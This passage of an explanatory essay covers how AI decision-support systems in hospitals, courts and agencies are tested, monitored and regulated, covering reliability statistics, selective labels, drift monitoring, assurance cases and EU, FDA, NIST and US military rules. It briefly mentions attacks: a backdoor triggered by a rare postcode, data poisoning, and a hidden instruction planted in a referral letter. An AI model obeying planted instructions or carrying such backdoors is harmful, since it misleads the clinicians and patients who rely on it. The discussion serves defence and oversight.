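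Another response is to design the wider system so that nobody has to rely on such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which safety assessments never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. The plants have separate safety mechanisms to reduce the remaining risk. A hospital could likewise test its dosing model on about 30,000 cases, which would take two years, and add a maximum-dose rule that doesn't depend on the model.

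### What earlier evidence can add

Test results are rarely the only evidence. Engineers may have analysed the design, or the vendor may have a good record with similar products. Zhao and colleagues show how to combine such evidence with test results without overstating what is known.

Suppose an assessor has confidence $\theta$, before any testing, that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious target $\varepsilon$. The assessor claims nothing else about the failure rate, except that it can't be below some tiny minimum. The method then fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible. If the target has been met, it assumes that the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$. If it hasn't, it assumes that the rate is only just above $p$, the limit that the assessor wants to prove, because such a system is the hardest to expose. Every case without failure multiplies the odds in the system's favour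 by $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-p)$, and the assessor can stop when they reach 19 to 1, which is 95%. For small rates, this takes about

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(19\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

cases.

For the dosing model, let $p$ be one in 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ one in 100,000. With 90% prior confidence, the hospital needs about 755 cases instead of 2,995. With 10%, it needs about 5,190. Zhao and colleagues give the example of showing that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Someone with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and someone with 10% needs 476 million.

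A prior confidence of 90% might come from the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose last $n$ projects all met their target. If an observer starts with no opinion about the developer's methods, the probability that the next project will succeed is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so 90% would take eight successes and no failures. The earlier projects also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that similarity. Few vendors of medical or legal models can have such a record, so a hospital should probably treat a three-quarters reduction in testing as a best case.

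Prior beliefs matter even more after a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask how many cases would give a 99% probability that the next 46 will be failure-free. If every failure rate is considered equally likely in advance, the answer is 4,602 cases if none fails and 9,229 if one does. But an assessor who commits to only a few of the probabilities implied by that assumption, and takes the worst case for the rest, needs 39,000 to 47,000 cases if none fails and 52,000 to 63,000 if one does.

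Salako and Muhammad report that fixing the fault after a failure and restarting the count from zero is less cautious than it sounds. If the failure came at case 1,000, restarting would end the test after 5,602 cases. Keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix changed nothing would end it after 9,229.

All these calculations assume that failures are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from independence significantly changed the result. If the dosing model makes the same mistake for every child with a particular kidney disease, 2,995 prescriptions for 600 children provide less evidence than one prescription for each of 2,995 children.

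### Cases that somebody picks

A test on random cases is weak evidence that a system can withstand an attacker, because the attacker chooses the case. If the rare postcode that triggers a contractor's backdoor appears in one record in 100,000, a test on 2,995 random records has a 3% chance of including it, but the attacker can use it every time. A larger random test is an inefficient way to look for such a weakness, so the hospital also needs people who deliberately try to break the system. If they fail, that result can't be converted into an error rate.

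### A new version or a new hospital

Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody can calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. For learned systems, the product often changes as well. If the vendor of the dosing model retrains it every month, the hospital cannot finish a 75-day test of any version before the next one replaces it.

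Running each new version on the old cases takes minutes and is worth doing, but the results become weaker evidence if the engineers see which cases failed and adjust the next version to pass them. The old cases also can't show how the new version handles types of patients who have only recently started to arrive.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how far an old road test can count as evidence for a new version of their car, or for the same car in a new city. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed, because the assessor had strong evidence about the old version before its road test but is only moderately confident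 that the new one is no worse.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A test also needs the right answer for each case, but the decision itself often prevents anyone from learning it. When a court detains a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether he would have returned if released. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive well beyond criminal justice, especially in decisions that screen people in or out.

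*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a gap in the evidence that D'Amour encountered while advising a small-loans company. When a loan officer approved an application that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But when the officer refused an application that the model would have approved, no loan was made, so the company had no direct evidence of whether the applicant would have repaid.

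A randomised trial gets around part of the problem. Suppose judges detain a share $d$ of defendants, and a share $a$ of all defendants are released and miss their trial. Let $q$ be the unknown share who would miss it if everybody were released. The judges must then have detained $q-a$ of these, so they detained the remaining $d-(q-a)$ needlessly. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives an error rate of

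$$a + d - (q-a) = 2a + d - q.$$

If judges detain 25% of defendants, and 10% are released and miss their trial, then $q$, the share who would miss their trial if released, and the error rate could each be anywhere from 10% to 35%. Suppose the court shows judges a risk score in a random half of cases. Apart from chance, $q$ is the same in both halves, so it cancels when we compare their error rates. If the judges who see the score detain 27%, and 8% are released and miss their trial, the score has reduced errors by two percentage points, whatever $q$ is.

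*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges chose between releasing people on a signature and requiring cash bail, and in a random half of the hearings they received a recommendation based on age and criminal history. The recommendations didn't significantly improve their decisions. The method relies on the recommendation affecting defendants only through the judge's decision, so it could fail if judges told defendants what the recommendation was.

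The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Ben-Michael's team could only put upper and lower limits on how well it would have done. The uncertainty comes from cases where the algorithm recommended release on a signature and the judge required cash. Among judges who didn't see the recommendation, these were only 9% of cases, since the algorithm was usually harsher than the judge. The limits were therefore narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judges, about both missed court dates and new violent crime. The limits would have been wider for a more lenient algorithm.

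An exact answer requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes two. The first is that, among people with the same records, the decision is unrelated to the outcome. The second is that every kind of person has some chance of either decision. The first assumption fails if, for example, a judge releases defendants because their families have come to court, and such defendants are more likely to return.

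Retraining on the visible outcomes can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which every accepted case turns out well. A model retrained on those cases alone moves to the most extreme setting allowed, because its data contain no evidence against that setting.

The same paper notes that a final diagnosis exists only for patients doctors tested. The hospital can reduce this gap by blood-testing a random sample of the patients its triage model labels "can wait". A court can hardly release a random sample of the defendants it considers dangerous, but it can compare similar defendants whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient judges.

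### Monitoring for drift

Any test result goes out of date, so institutions also monitor the system's inputs, outputs or errors while it is in use.

Inputs and outputs are available at once. The hospital can compare this month's patients with those in the original test, or check whether the model suddenly labels twice as many people "urgent". A common measure, which banks use for credit scores, is the population stability index. It sorts cases into groups and calculates

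$$\sum_i (b_i - a_i)\ln\frac{b_i}{a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the share of cases in group $i$ during the test and $b_i$ is the share now. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no important change.

Suppose the children's clinic nearby closes, and children rise from 5% of the hospital's patients to 10%. With two groups, children and adults, the index is 0.037. The monitor raises no alarm, although the model was trained on adults and the share of children has doubled. Monitoring inputs can also miss a change in what the inputs mean. If a new infection rarely causes fever, recorded temperatures may look normal while the model becomes much worse at recognising who is ill. Many other changes in inputs are harmless, so a sensitive monitor raises many needless alarms.

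Counting errors is more direct but slower. The hospital sees about 96 urgent patients a week, and its original model misses 10% of them. Suppose a change in patients raises this to 15%. If the hospital raises an alarm when the model misses 19 or more in a week, it gets a false alarm only about once in seven years, but each week after the change has only a 12% chance of triggering an alarm. The alarm therefore takes about eight weeks on average, during which the model misses about 39 more patients than it would have before the change. If doctors take another month to establish who was really urgent, the number of extra missed patients rises to about 60. A method that adds up small excesses from week to week would usually respond sooner, but the hospital would still have to wait a month for the doctors' findings.

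For other systems, it takes longer to learn whether an output was correct. The Swedish mammography trial needed years of follow-up to count its interval cancers, and a court waits months for a trial date. An institution that monitors only errors may therefore use a failing model for a year before it has any evidence of the failure. It can shorten the delay by having experts review a random sample of recent cases, although an expert who works from the same record may make the same mistake as the model.

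Successful use can also look like failure. If doctors treat every flagged patient early and some therefore never become seriously ill, those patients add to the false alarms in the records. Engineers who retrain the model on these records would train it to stop flagging similar patients.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence a reader can check. A good case also records remaining doubts. The method is older than machine learning. Britain required such cases for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people.

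For the imaginary emergency department, the main claim could be that over the next year the model and the nurse together will leave fewer than one in twelve urgent patients in the waiting room. The table outlines an argument for this claim.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses at most 11% of urgent patients | It missed 500 of 5,000 last year | The vendor may update it |
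| Nurses correct at least 25% of these misses | They corrected 30% in an audit of 400 | They may check less carefully after the audit |
| The records show who was really urgent | Doctors reviewed each file after 30 days | Some patients went home and fell ill elsewhere |
| Next year's patients will be similar | Monthly comparison of inputs | Small groups can change unnoticed |
| Attackers won't change many labels | Access controls and query logs | Referral letters come from outside |

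The argument is that at most $0.11 \times 0.75 = 8.25\%$ of urgent patients remain uncorrected. The 11% and 75% figures each have a 95% confidence level, so both hold with at least 90% confidence, provided that the other three claims are true.

The claim about the records is the weakest part of the argument, because both percentages depend on it and a larger test wouldn't fix it. Suppose another 200 urgent patients were labelled "can wait", sent home and never identified as urgent. The model would then have missed 700 of 5,200, or 13.5%. Even if nurses had corrected 30% of the misses, 9.4% would remain and the main claim would be false. The hospital could phone 3,000 randomly chosen patients out of the 88,000 whom the model labelled "can wait". If it reached all of them and found no unrecorded misses, it could be 95% confident that there were fewer than about 88 among the 88,000.

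Two methods are prominent for learned systems. *AMLAS*, which the University of York published in 2021, guides developers through six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. At the data stage, for example, developers have to show that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. This could have exposed the shortage of women with unusual heart attack symptoms in the triage model's data. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the part of the argument about the nurse belongs in a wider case.

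*Assurance 2.0*, proposed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in 2020, focuses on the quality of the argument. Whoever writes the argument has to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false, and show how they resolved each one or why the remaining risk is acceptable. They should also ask how much more likely each piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, 2,995 safe doses in a row are about 15 times as likely from a model that fails once in 10,000 cases as from one that fails once in 1,000. A certificate that the developers followed a documented process might be almost as likely for either model, in which case it adds little support for the claim.

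Published examples are still mostly demonstrations. In 2022, Festor and others examined the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends sepsis treatment. They defined four hazards, such as dangerous changes in dose. For three of the four, the system recommended fewer hazardous actions than doctors had taken, and retraining it to account for the hazards improved it further. The comparison used past records, so it didn't test how patients would fare under the system's advice. Another team used AMLAS to build a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, but only for a simple simulated road. England's health service has long required clinical safety cases for health software, so they are also in routine use.

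### Do authors argue for the conclusion they want?

The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather they looked for ways it could be unsafe.

The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is the best-known example. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case had become a paperwork exercise.

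Defenders reply that the fault was in how people wrote that case. The Nimrod review recommended keeping such cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases". Assurance 2.0 tries to build Leveson's advice into its method by requiring a search for defeaters. Writing an argument down also lets outsiders see which claims lack good evidence.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because authors who must list doubts can choose ones they already know how to answer. There is also little experimental evidence on whether assurance cases make systems safer. Much probably depends on who looks for the defeaters. In the triage case, the vendor has no reason to pay for 3,000 phone calls that could only weaken its claim. The hospital would therefore need a reviewer who can demand the calls and whose fee doesn't depend on approval.

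## What do laws and standards require?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the broadest law on decision support, requires some vendors to let an independent reviewer look for weaknesses and lets others judge their own products. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for emergency triage, benefit eligibility, and several police and court uses, as well as medical devices that need an outside assessment. For example, an independent body examines a diagnostic device, while the maker of a model for benefit claims checks its own compliance.

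### How much remaining risk is acceptable?

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks, remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it can't remove, and inform users about the rest. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify who decides, so in practice the provider makes the first judgement.

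Providers must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. They can choose the thresholds but can't loosen them after a bad result. Suppose one provider sets a maximum miss rate of 15% for urgent patients and another sets 5%. In the imaginary hospital, with 5,000 urgent patients a year, those thresholds allow 750 and 250 misses, and both providers could pass their own tests. An authority could object that 15% isn't appropriate for triage, but the Act sets no limit that it could cite.

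Lawyers have tried to make "acceptable" more precise. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* supported European Parliament amendments to the draft that tied acceptability more clearly to what is reasonable. The final text doesn't apply the word "reasonably" to the judgement of acceptability, but *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting it to include reasonableness anyway, partly through an older safety principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. On that reading, if one extra measurement at the triage desk would halve the misses at little cost, a vendor that left it out could hardly call those misses acceptable.

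### Article 15 and its list of attacks

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Providers must also state the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. A hospital will therefore get a figure, though it could learn little about missed patients from one overall accuracy figure.

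Article 15 treats ordinary errors and attacks separately, much as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) does. Systems have to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup plans. They also have to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs, and here the article lists what providers should address where appropriate:

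- poisoned training data
- poisoned pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

For each, the provider's measures should prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. A hidden instruction in a referral letter would presumably count as an input designed to make the model err. The article applies less clearly to a claimant who doctors his own documents, because it refers to "unauthorised third parties" and the agency has invited him to submit documents.

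The duty applies to the AI system as a whole, according to *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the draft Act by the European Commission's research centre. The duty therefore doesn't require a resistant model in every case. A vendor could meet part of it with access controls and limits on queries, which Raff and colleagues would often prefer.

### Can anyone comply with a duty to resist attacks?

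Judging by NIST's 2025 taxonomy, nobody can comply fully. Vassilev and colleagues call the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process", because for many tasks no theoretically secure learning algorithm exists. They list adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the three kinds of defence against manipulated inputs that have held up. All three trade accuracy for robustness and require more computation for training, and formal verification doesn't yet scale to large models.

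Poisoning is even harder to defend against when the attacker wants to change the output for only a few chosen cases. Researchers have also proved limits on what any defence can do when the target is a whole subgroup of cases. A theoretical result shows that if a language model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. A model that reads both an image and a text is not necessarily harder to fool, since an attacker may need to manipulate only one of them.

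Buyers can't easily compare defences because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, papers rely on different assumptions and methods. They want researchers to try to break their own defences and to report accuracy and robustness together.

This limits what Article 15 can require in practice. A provider can show that it used suitable defences and tested them hard, but usually can't show that the system withstands every attack on the list. Making a model resistant can also reduce its accuracy. In the hospital's quiet year, a resistant model was worth using only if it lost less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, so an inspector who insisted on one could easily increase the number of wrong labels.

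NIST's document is voluntary, and NIST deliberately makes no recommendation in it on how much risk to accept. It favours adversarial testing before release because testing blocks many attacks and makes the rest harder. For high-stakes uses, it advises organisations to consider further measures.

### Article 14 and the reviewer's awareness

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the EU AI Act mentions.

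Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this puts the duty partly on the wrong party. The provider designs the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse sees in an hour. They also question whether the law should require awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk. Their doubt seems justified, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when researchers planted errors in the AI's advice.

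Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face matching. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the article doesn't require them to use different evidence, so both could compare the same photographs again, as the detective did in Angela Lipps's case. National or EU law can also waive the second person's confirmation as disproportionate for police and border use, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

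### When do these duties begin?

None of these three articles binds providers yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them six days before the first deadline of 2 August 2026. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for uses that the Act lists itself, such as triage, benefit claims, policing and courts
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

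The regulation gives late technical standards and late national authorities as the reasons. European standards bodies write *harmonised standards*, which turn a law's general duties into technical requirements. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until then, each provider has to work out alone what "appropriate" means. One of the standards, EN 18228 on risk management, ranks safe design first, protective measures second, and user information and training last, according to VDE, the German electrical engineering association. Such a general standard is unlikely to set a limit on how many urgent patients a triage model may miss.

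Many older systems will be exempt for longer. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, and the vendor can keep selling new copies of an unchanged type. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore use an old triage model indefinitely, and its vendor would have a reason to avoid improvements large enough to count as a significant change.

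Under the Omnibus, providers and users of AI now have to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The Omnibus also gives the European Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace parts of Articles 9 to 15. So how much of the three articles will apply to a medical device is still partly open.

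### When does American software escape review?

In the United States, the first question is whether medical software counts as a device at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains that Congress excluded some decision support from that definition in 2016. The agency doesn't review excluded software before sale. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, a program has to meet all four of these conditions:

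1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker doesn't intend her to rely primarily on it.

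The skin clinic's model fails the first condition because it analyses photographs for diagnosis. A program that warns a doctor about combining two drugs and shows her the guideline behind the warning would probably meet all four conditions. The triage model probably fails the fourth because nurses cannot retrace how it arrived at 0.04.

Lack of time can also rule out independent review. CITI Program, an American training organisation, reports that software for time-critical decisions generally fails the fourth condition. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the January 2026 revision also moved the agency's discussion of automation bias to this condition. This makes sense because a clinician with seconds to decide will tend to accept whatever is on the screen.

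Another part of the revision may encourage doctors to accept the software's recommendations. In slides on the guidance, the FDA describes a policy of *enforcement discretion* for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. This means the agency doesn't intend to apply the device rules, even if the software falls under them. A single answer is quicker to read than a list, but it gives the doctor no alternatives to consider.

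These commentaries describe the guidance of 6 January 2026, which the FDA replaced with the current version on 29 January. Such guidance isn't legally binding.

Under the fourth condition, software can be exempt from agency review because doctors are able to review the basis for its recommendations, whether or not they do. The maker has to explain that basis, but doesn't have to show how often doctors who read the explanation catch a wrong recommendation.

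### Planned changes to a model

Software that counts as a device usually needs FDA review before sale, and a significant change can require another review. This process is poorly suited to models that vendors retrain every few months. In December 2024 the FDA therefore finalised guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, which Congress had authorised two years earlier. The maker submits a plan with the device, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan may need one.

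The vendor of the children's dosing model could promise to retrain on new prescriptions every month, test each version on 2,995 fresh cases, and release it only if none of the doses is dangerous. A regulator would then see the pass mark before anyone knew the result, which Article 9 does not ensure.

But repeated testing weakens the promise. Suppose the vendor produces twelve versions in a year and each recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 cases. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$. Under a careful plan, earlier failures would count as evidence against later versions, or each failure would be followed by a longer test.

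### A military policy

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The US Department of Defense has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive mainly concerns autonomous weapons, but it also covers weapon systems that find or rank possible targets and leave the choice to an operator, which makes them a form of decision support.

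The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't always require a person to approve each shot. Its testing rules are more specific and require developers to show that a system works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Developers must also make failures less likely and less harmful. Screens must be understandable to trained operators, and a system that changes through machine learning may have to be tested again.

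The directive mentions adaptive attackers more explicitly than Article 15 does. But it covers weapon systems, and the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo wasn't part of one. An intelligence report can lead to a military operation without going through any of the directive's tests.

### Duties to follow a process or to show results

All of these rules mainly require people to assess risks, run tests, train staff and write plans. A law could instead require results, for example that fewer than one in twelve urgent patients stay in the waiting room.

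The case for imposing duties about process rather than results is mostly practical. An inspector can check a process before anyone gets hurt, whereas results come later and sometimes can't be observed at all. For example, a court that detains a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Confirming a very low failure rate would also take too many cases. A single bad result proves little, because even a good system is sometimes wrong, and a bad system can get through a year without failures by luck.

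Critics such as Ben Green reply that a layer of defence can be present and still achieve almost nothing. A hospital could give every nurse a button to overrule the model and a leaflet on automation bias, and still find that the nurses correct few of the model's errors.

Duties to show results also have a weakness, because the institution usually measures its own results. A hospital that phoned 3,000 patients to look for unrecorded misses would find more than a hospital that phoned nobody, so a law that punished high counts would reward the hospital that didn't look. It could also tempt hospitals to label nearly everybody urgent, which would lower the miss rate but make the queue useless. A duty to show results therefore needs to include a process duty specifying who counts the misses, how, and for which groups of patients.

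Regulators have recently been most concerned about the burden of their own rules. The Omnibus describes compliance costs as heavier than expected, though it also claims not to reduce protection. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the FDA's commissioner, who wanted the new guidance to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". It adds that the agency didn't ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

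Developers had pressed for such changes. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports the complaint that the 2022 guidance added conditions that weren't in the statute and so held back useful software. The chairman of the Senate's health committee was among the critics. Developers also have a fair argument against a pure duty to show results, since they don't control how a hospital sets its threshold or staffs its triage desk.

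Completing the required process does little to comfort the people a decision affects. Keith Magnuson, the Medicare patient whose injections the programme refused three times, may have had all the review the rules required, but he still needed to know why he was refused and how to get the decision changed quickly. Article 86 of the AI Act goes some way towards this. It gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, but it doesn't reverse the decision.

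The most promising compromise is probably a duty to publish independently measured results. Vendors could still choose their methods, and hospitals, courts and the public could see whether those methods work. This wouldn't settle how many misses are too many, which is a political question currently obscured by the use of the word "acceptable".

### Who should pay when every layer was present?

Suppose the vendor and the hospital did everything the law requires, but the woman with the aching jaw was still sent to the waiting room and left with a damaged heart. Most claims against hospitals and doctors depend on negligence, so she would have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. If everyone took reasonable care, she bears the loss herself. Following the rules is strong evidence of reasonable care, though it doesn't always prove it.

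A claim against the vendor might be easier in Europe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. A wrong label isn't automatically a defect. The court asks whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a vendor that declared a 10% miss rate can argue that its model performed as described. Courts can presume a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements, but that doesn't help her if the vendor met them all. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely, and that might help her.

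The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not months in jail after a false face match or a benefit that an agency wrongly refused. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in such cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had wanted it to free consumers from having to prove fault at all.

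The main argument for liability without fault is that it spreads the loss. The hospital's original model misses 500 urgent patients a year, and 350 remain after nurses correct 30% of them. If a tenth of the 350 suffer lasting harm worth €200,000 each, the total is €7 million. Without compensation, those 35 people bear the whole loss. If the hospital or vendor pays and passes on the cost, each of the 100,000 patients bears €70. Liability also gives whoever pays a reason to reduce misses, even misses that no regulation covers.

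Developers can object that they would have to pay even though their system does better than the alternative. If nurses working alone would leave 600 urgent patients in the waiting room, the system has prevented 250 of those cases. Yet a hospital that used it would owe €7 million, while one that relied on nurses would owe nothing unless the nurses had been negligent. A rule that applies only to machines could therefore push hospitals towards the more dangerous option.

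This is a good objection to treating the two differently, but not to compensation itself. New Zealand compensates injuries from medical treatment regardless of fault, and a similar scheme could cover wrong triage by a nurse, a model or both. A common fund would weaken the incentive to improve unless hospitals and vendors with more errors paid more into it. Hospitals and vendors would also have to divide the bill, ideally according to what each controls. In this case, the vendor chose training data with few women who had these symptoms, and the hospital chose the threshold.

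Article 9 strengthens the case for such a scheme because it lets a provider accept risks that fall on people who had no part in the judgement. The same argument applies to a state that gains from faster face searches and occasionally jails the wrong person, since it can spread the cost over all taxpayers.

### What each instrument asks for

| Instrument | Defences against attack | Measured performance | Human oversight | Correct outcomes |
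|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Yes, with a list of attacks | Yes, against thresholds the provider sets | Yes, including awareness of automation bias | No, remaining risk must be acceptable |
| FDA guidance, software outside the device definition | No | No | Assumed, since the clinician can review the basis | No |
| FDA guidance, planned changes to a device | Not its main subject | Yes, against criteria in the authorised plan | Depends on the device | No |
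| NIST's 2025 taxonomy (voluntary) | Describes them and their limits | Recommends adversarial testing | Not its subject | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, including adaptive opponents | Yes, in realistic tests | Yes, at "appropriate levels" | No, failures must be rare and limited |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Only as part of expected safety | No | No | No, but makers pay for harm from defects |
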